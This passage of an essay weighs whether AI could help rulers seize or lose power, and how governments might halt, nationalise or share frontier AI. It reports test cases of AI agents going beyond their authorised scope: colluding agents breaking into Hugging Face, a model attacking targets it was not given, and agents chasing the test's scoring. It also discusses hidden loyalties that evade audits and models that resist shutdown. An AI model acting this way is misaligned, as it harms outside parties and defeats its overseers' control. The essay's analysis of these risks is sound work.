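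Carvalho expects a small group to end up with nearly everything, while Kulveit and colleagues think that group might control very little. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and questions whether their mechanisms would work. One reason for doubt is the political replacement effect, since a slow loss of power gives rulers time to block its cause. But each government in this scenario automates because its foreign rivals do, which makes blocking less attractive. Rulers might also fail to notice their loss of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure". A ruler who saw tax revenue rising and crime falling might not realise that he no longer chose the policies.

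### What AI agents did in 2026

AI systems that companies have already built provide some evidence on whether AI follows its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have earned a lot of money from the model, so it probably considered the problem serious.

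A more dramatic failure came in July, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

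METR thought these agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. They were not serving a rival master, but their behaviour should still worry a ruler who hopes to use AI as a guard. Coup-proofing often depends on keeping units from talking to one another, and these agents communicated anyway. An interest in the scorer could also be a problem in an AI adviser that learns from the ruler's approval. The ruler is then the scorer, and the adviser may get better at pleasing him than at governing. Even without any aim of gaining power, it could end up controlling what he believes, as Sejanus did.

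The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with some of its safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model. Two models are not enough to establish that more capable models stray more often, and ordinary customers do not get a version without those safeguards.

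People can also be at fault when AI systems do something unintended. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A ruler who gave careless orders to a perfectly obedient army could also get results they didn't intend.

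On this evidence, a ruler who replaced his guards with AI agents in 2026 would have been taking a great risk, which is a reason to doubt that loyal machine armies will arrive soon. The evidence gives less support to Harari, because none of these agents is known to have tried to isolate or manipulate a leader. Davidson and colleagues, however, are writing about later, more capable systems. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents stay within their instructions, since no business wants software that attacks strangers. If they succeed, they will also remove one obstacle to a ruler having an obedient AI army.

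### Whom would the AI obey?

The disagreement depends on whether developers can make AI reliably loyal, to whom it would be loyal, and whether a ruler could check. Carvalho's elite and Davidson's head of state need AI that is reliably loyal to them, and must be able to check that it is. Harari's dictator is in danger if any of these conditions fails.

Reliability matters more for machines than for people because copies of one model may all fail together. If a ruler has ten battalions of soldiers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being loyal, and he needs at least six to stay loyal, his chance of surviving is about 97 per cent. If he replaces them with ten battalions of robots that all run the same model, and that model has a 95 per cent chance of being loyal, his chance of surviving falls to 95 per cent, even though each robot is more dependable than the soldier it replaced.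 This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of soldiers, since real troops copy one another and often change sides together. The agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't all act alike either, since about 500 of them didn't take part. But a ruler would still need very good evidence before relying entirely on one model.

A ruler could buy models from several developers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend to protect democracy, but he would then depend on several companies. If he relied on one developer, he would have to consider whether the model would obey him or the company that trained it. If the developer had trained the model to put the law first, it might be reliable and still refuse the order he most wanted it to follow.

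It is difficult to check an AI system for hidden aims without access to the inside of the system. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched for an aim that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The teams that could examine its training data found the aim, but a team that could only question the model did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also found that outside audits rarely detected planted loyalties, while checks of the training data caught them reliably. Few rulers could examine training data themselves. They would have to trust experts or another AI system, which would itself need checking, so a ruler who got rid of his generals and ministers might still depend on a few dozen engineers.

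Better audits would help the public discover whether an army's robots secretly obeyed a company. But a president could use the same methods to learn whether the robots would obey him in a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter cannot now be sure how an AI system would react, and would run much less risk if he could find out reliably. Nixon could find out what his attorney general would do only by giving the order. A president with a private copy of an AI official could test the order on it a thousand times, in different wordings, before anyone else knew he was considering it. It therefore matters whether a legislature and independent auditors can also inspect the system, or only the ruler.

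## Will governments block, take over or share transformative AI?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, so from January 2027 they will be able to subpoena the companies that build the strongest AI systems to find out what those systems can do. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that they will start with hearings and demands for documents. President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Until then, the government will face conflicting pressures over AI.

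| Pressure | Pushes towards | Strength in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the people in office | Blocking | Weak so far |
| Voters' hostility | Blocking | Strong |
| Visible accidents | Blocking | Moderate: break-ins, but no known deaths |
| Military value | Takeover | Strong |
| Few producers | Takeover | Moderate: several companies compete |
| Rivalry with China | Private hands, or takeover if war looks close | Strong |
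| Revenue | Private hands | Strong |
| Dependence on the companies | Private hands | Strong |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens always gain from an innovation, so a ruler who is easy to replace adopts it to please them. Many Americans, however, seem to expect to lose from AI. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants governments to slow AI down, reports that 67 per cent of Americans think it is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. If voters expect to lose from a technology, the politicians who are easiest to replace have the most reason to block it, which is the opposite of what the model predicts for competitive democracies.

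Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a pause on new data centres until the state adopts tougher rules, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). Technology billionaires and business groups had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured data centres. But opponents often worry about electricity bills and water, and a company can settle such complaints by paying for its own power station or building in another state.

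Trump cannot run again, so he is less exposed to voters and, like the contested ruler in the simplified example, has little future in office to protect. Overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could win that many votes without another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

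The Trump administration has been more interested in owning companies than in running them. It has acquired stakes in 41 businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has said he is open to adding the chipmaker Nvidia. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the government already takes an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of revenue from certain AI chip sales to China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of his company. Small stakes like these bring the government money but little control, and they give it a reason to let the industry grow.

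A full takeover would also leave the government without a choice of supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government with only one capable AI supplier has no leverage over it. If Hegseth merged the companies into one project, he would depend on the people who ran it.

The US government will probably leave frontier AI in private hands until 2029, while taking control of military uses, collecting some of the revenue and occasionally stopping a single model, as it did with Fable 5. A takeover would become much more likely if the US went to war with China or one company pulled far ahead. A halt would become much more likely if an accident hurt ordinary people. China's government already commands its companies, so it has less need to take them over. This forecast would look wrong if Congress overrode a veto to impose binding limits, or if the government reserved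 most of the country's AI chips for itself.

### The closing window

A government that decides to stop AI development in 2029 may no longer be able to. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what would take that ability away, starting from a plan for a halt. Under this plan, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into ways of training powerful models with less computing. Each state would let its rivals check that it complied. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was already catastrophically dangerous.

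Barnett describes 15 developments that could make such a plan much harder or impossible to carry out. They fall into four groups:

- Governments may lose track of the chips because of smuggling, secret stockpiles or new factories, or fail to detect what people do with them.
- The limit on training may stop working, either because better methods need less computing or because developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites.
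- Somebody may train a catastrophically dangerous model, publish it, or release one that can copy itself and resist shutdown.
- A halt may become politically impossible because the economy depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, or states refuse inspection or go to war.

He rates four of the 15 as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political, such as the influence of AI companies. The nearly irreversible ones all involve knowledge or software. A legislature can pass a law it rejected a year earlier, but it cannot make researchers forget a more efficient method or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

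A government that waits for better evidence can still act later only if none of the irreversible changes happens first, and Barnett argues that nobody can say beforehand how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the dangerous one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will one day need to stop AI, and that each year of waiting carries a 15 per cent chance of losing the ability to do so. A year's delay then creates a 1.5 per cent chance that governments will need to stop AI and be unable to. If the resulting harm would be a catastrophe, it is worth giving up a good deal to keep the option open.

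Barnett suggests modest measures. Governments would require new chips to report their location, keep the number of chip factories small, and make companies report dangerous capabilities and accidents. They would also encourage small users to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. None of this would stop anyone from training a model, and a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need much the same measures.

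The political danger of tracking chips may outweigh the expense, because a government that can locate every chip can also cut off a critic's company from computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that nobody gains too much power, while Barnett wants the chips gathered where inspectors can find them. Most of both aims could be met if several countries each hosted a few large, monitored sites. Putting all the sites on one government's territory would be easier to arrange but more dangerous.

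### Four proposals

Supporters of an international halt argue that it makes no difference who owns an AI system if nobody can control it. In their view, companies and governments keep building because each expects the others to, and only a verified agreement would let them all stop at once. Conditions for such an agreement are unusually good for now, since most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and two countries dominate the field. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties while deeply distrusting each other. But he concedes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research, perhaps enforced through regular interviews with researchers. Such limits would be harder to defend in a free country than limits on chips.

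Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a state-led AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become decisive in war, and he thinks private companies cannot protect their models' weights from Chinese spies. He argues that a system capable of overthrowing governments should be controlled through a chain of command backed by laws and courts, as nuclear weapons are, rather than by a chief executive. He predicts that the US government will be running such a project by 2027 or 2028, though the companies may remain private and work as contractors. He also argues that the project's lead would give the US something to offer other countries in return for accepting safety rules.

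A government could centralise AGI development without buying anybody out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban. It also warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are would.

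Other supporters of public ownership care more about who gets the money and political influence. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) describes, but disagrees with, the argument of economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett. They say the public deserves a dividend because public money paid for much of the underlying research and the models learned from everyone's data. They also argue that public ownership would stop a few firms from turning their wealth into power. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, offers a precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the government's factories and unfinished dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, promising a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned company that brought cheap electricity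 to the region.

Khanna answers that AI has several layers. The argument from danger has some force for the strongest models, less for chips and data centres, and hardly any for the thousands of firms that build products on top of them. He also expects a nationalised laboratory to be slower and less capable, which may be an advantage to someone who fears the technology.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues for private competition. He says that nobody knows in advance which uses of AI will turn out well, and that competing firms find out by trying. If the government owned the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose the winners and would do so for political reasons. They could also restrict speech, since AI is a means of communication. He rejects even small government stakes in AI companies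 for the same reasons, and would address inequality and danger through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Companies competing to be first may neglect safety, which is a problem for Thierer's position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that developers who want to cooperate on safety worry about antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. A legislature could fix that with a narrow exemption, which would be easier to pass than strict general rules that the affected companies oppose.

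Deterrence requires the least of governments because they do not have to trust one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of it, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then hack the training run, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state expects this and so does not try for dominance. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this situation already exists. It recommends that governments make the situation more stable by agreeing on which acts would provoke which response and by building data centres away from cities.

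Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI just in time would have to know which training run was the dangerous one, and Barnett's argument that nobody can see such thresholds beforehand applies to saboteurs too. A nervous government might strike early, for the same reason that a ruler strikes a growing ally while it is still weak. If training were spread over many small sites, the government would have no obvious target. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have become more worried about the technology itself. He wrote in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, and that researchers would have to leave their "default path".

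### One project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, consider three effects of merging the Western developers into one project.

Merging Western companies' AI projects into one would end the race between those companies, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between states. The effect on the West's lead is also unclear, because a single project could pool the companies' chips but would lose the stimulus of competition. A government could protect one project better than several companies could protect themselves, but spies would try harder to get into it. Hadshar and Davidson find the effect on power much clearer. With several projects, each developer's rivals can expose its abuses, offer customers an alternative and build defences against its systems, and merging would remove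 these checks. They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, and recommend working to improve whichever arrangement comes about.

This is careful reasoning about something that has never happened, so it is much weaker evidence than a record of past projects would be. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the danger of losing control of a system against the danger of somebody using it to seize power. Suppose, using invented figures, that five competing companies each have a 4 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. If those chances are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one company will lose control. A single project with no domestic rival might take more care and cut the risk to 2 per cent. It would still be the worse choice if it created more than about a 17 per cent chance of somebody using the system to seize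 power, assuming that competition would have prevented this entirely. People tend to favour one project if they fear accidents most and several if they fear coups most.

An alliance might reduce the second danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares companies, a national project and a US-led project shared with allies on seven criteria, including safety, security and legitimacy. It rates the allied project as more legitimate than a national one, because several elected governments would answer for it. It rates the allied project's security as worse than a national project's but better than a company's. But if the allies could only complain, Washington would still control the chips on its own soil. They would need to control something the project could not run without, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print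 the most advanced chips.

### Officials or executives

Aschenbrenner trusts officials more than executives, while Thierer trusts officials less. Voters can remove elected officials, as they did in November, and courts can overrule them, as Judge Lin did. But officials can also hide their mistakes by classifying them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says the administration acquired its 41 stakes without approval from Congress, and he compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

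Two recent cases suggest that boards can have little control over the executives who answer to them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang in November 2026 over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later, reportedly under heavy lobbying from the White House. Trump said publicly that he "felt very strongly about it".

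The Nvidia case suggests that the choice between control by officials and control by executives is partly a false one. If a president can save a chief executive from his own board, the executive owes him a favour, and each has a reason to protect the other. So whether the two groups are independent of each other may matter more than which of them is in charge. By that standard, it is better for the government to regulate a company without owning shares in it, and for the company to sell mainly to the public rather than depend on government contracts.

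### Would rivals keep to the limits?

In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced the agreement on television. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also said it would not affect competition between the two countries. That same week, the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement.

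Even a written version would be very hard to check, because inspectors can count chips in a building but cannot tell from outside whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

The record of arms control suggests that states are more likely to keep agreements when compliance can be verified. The START treaties limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count, and both sides largely kept to the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Laboratories are easier to hide than missile silos. Training a frontier AI model still takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide, but running or improving one may not. States might therefore keep an agreement to limit large training runs, at least for a few years. They are much less likely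 to keep promises about research or about how their armies use AI models.

Governments can also get around a limit by stealing models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, any lead America gained through a state project or a faster private industry would be smaller than it looked, and China would lose less by agreeing to a halt that bound both countries.

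### Dividing control

All four proposals leave someone with a lot of power, so their supporters usually add safeguards that divide it. But each safeguard is a promise by the powerful to accept limits later, when they may have become strong enough to break that promise.

The September accord relies on external auditors hired by the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, and it approved misleading accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and let them publish their findings. The accord would then depend on the regulator, whom a president may be able to dismiss.

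For the most dangerous uses, such as an attack on another country's power grid, a system could require several people to approve, as a missile launch does. Suppose three officials hold keys and each has a 30 per cent chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, all three will approve it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the ruler can dismiss anyone who refuses, he will need to try about ten people on average to find three who are willing. Nixon found one willing official after trying only three. This safeguard therefore works only if different bodies appoint the key holders and the ruler cannot remove them quickly. It must also be impossible to bypass, but somebody who copied the model onto other machines could run it without any keys.

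Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. But whoever controls the training can change that rule. A president who accepted law-abiding robots while he needed the votes of Congress could order a new version once he had enough of the old ones. He might not need to retrain them if he could change the law or appoint the official who interprets it for them. Outsiders would need to be able to verify continuously which version was running, because it could be replaced after a single inspection.

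Legislators can oversee both AI companies and the president. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to The National Law Review. Wiblin adds that senators can question and reject nominees, and that Congress can attach AI measures to bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence budget. But no Congress can bind the next one. The majority of 2027 may lose in 2028, or its members may lose interest in oversight once their own party holds the White House, so a company that expects this can stall.

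Legislatures are also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If AI sped up events that much, five years' worth of change at the old pace would happen in the six months a committee might take to hold a hearing.

People who stand to lose from AI, or from limits on it, will resist unless somebody compensates them, and they have reason to doubt that the payments would continue. Kim mentions proposals to give citizens non-voting shares in AI companies. Such shares pay a dividend but give their owners no say if the company issues more shares to favored investors or moves its profits elsewhere. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans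 still receive a dividend, mainly because politicians who cut it risk losing votes, but that protection would be weak in a country whose rulers no longer needed the voters.

A guarantee would be more reliable if the losers kept something they could withhold. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests that journalists, researchers and artists should bargain as a group over the data that AI companies need, as unions bargain over labour. They could stop supplying new material if a company broke its word. However, they could not take back what a model had already learned, and they would lose their leverage if AI systems came to produce their own training data.

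Developers who fall behind would have to accept losses too. In its charter, OpenAI has promised since 2018 to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. Under the charter, this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.
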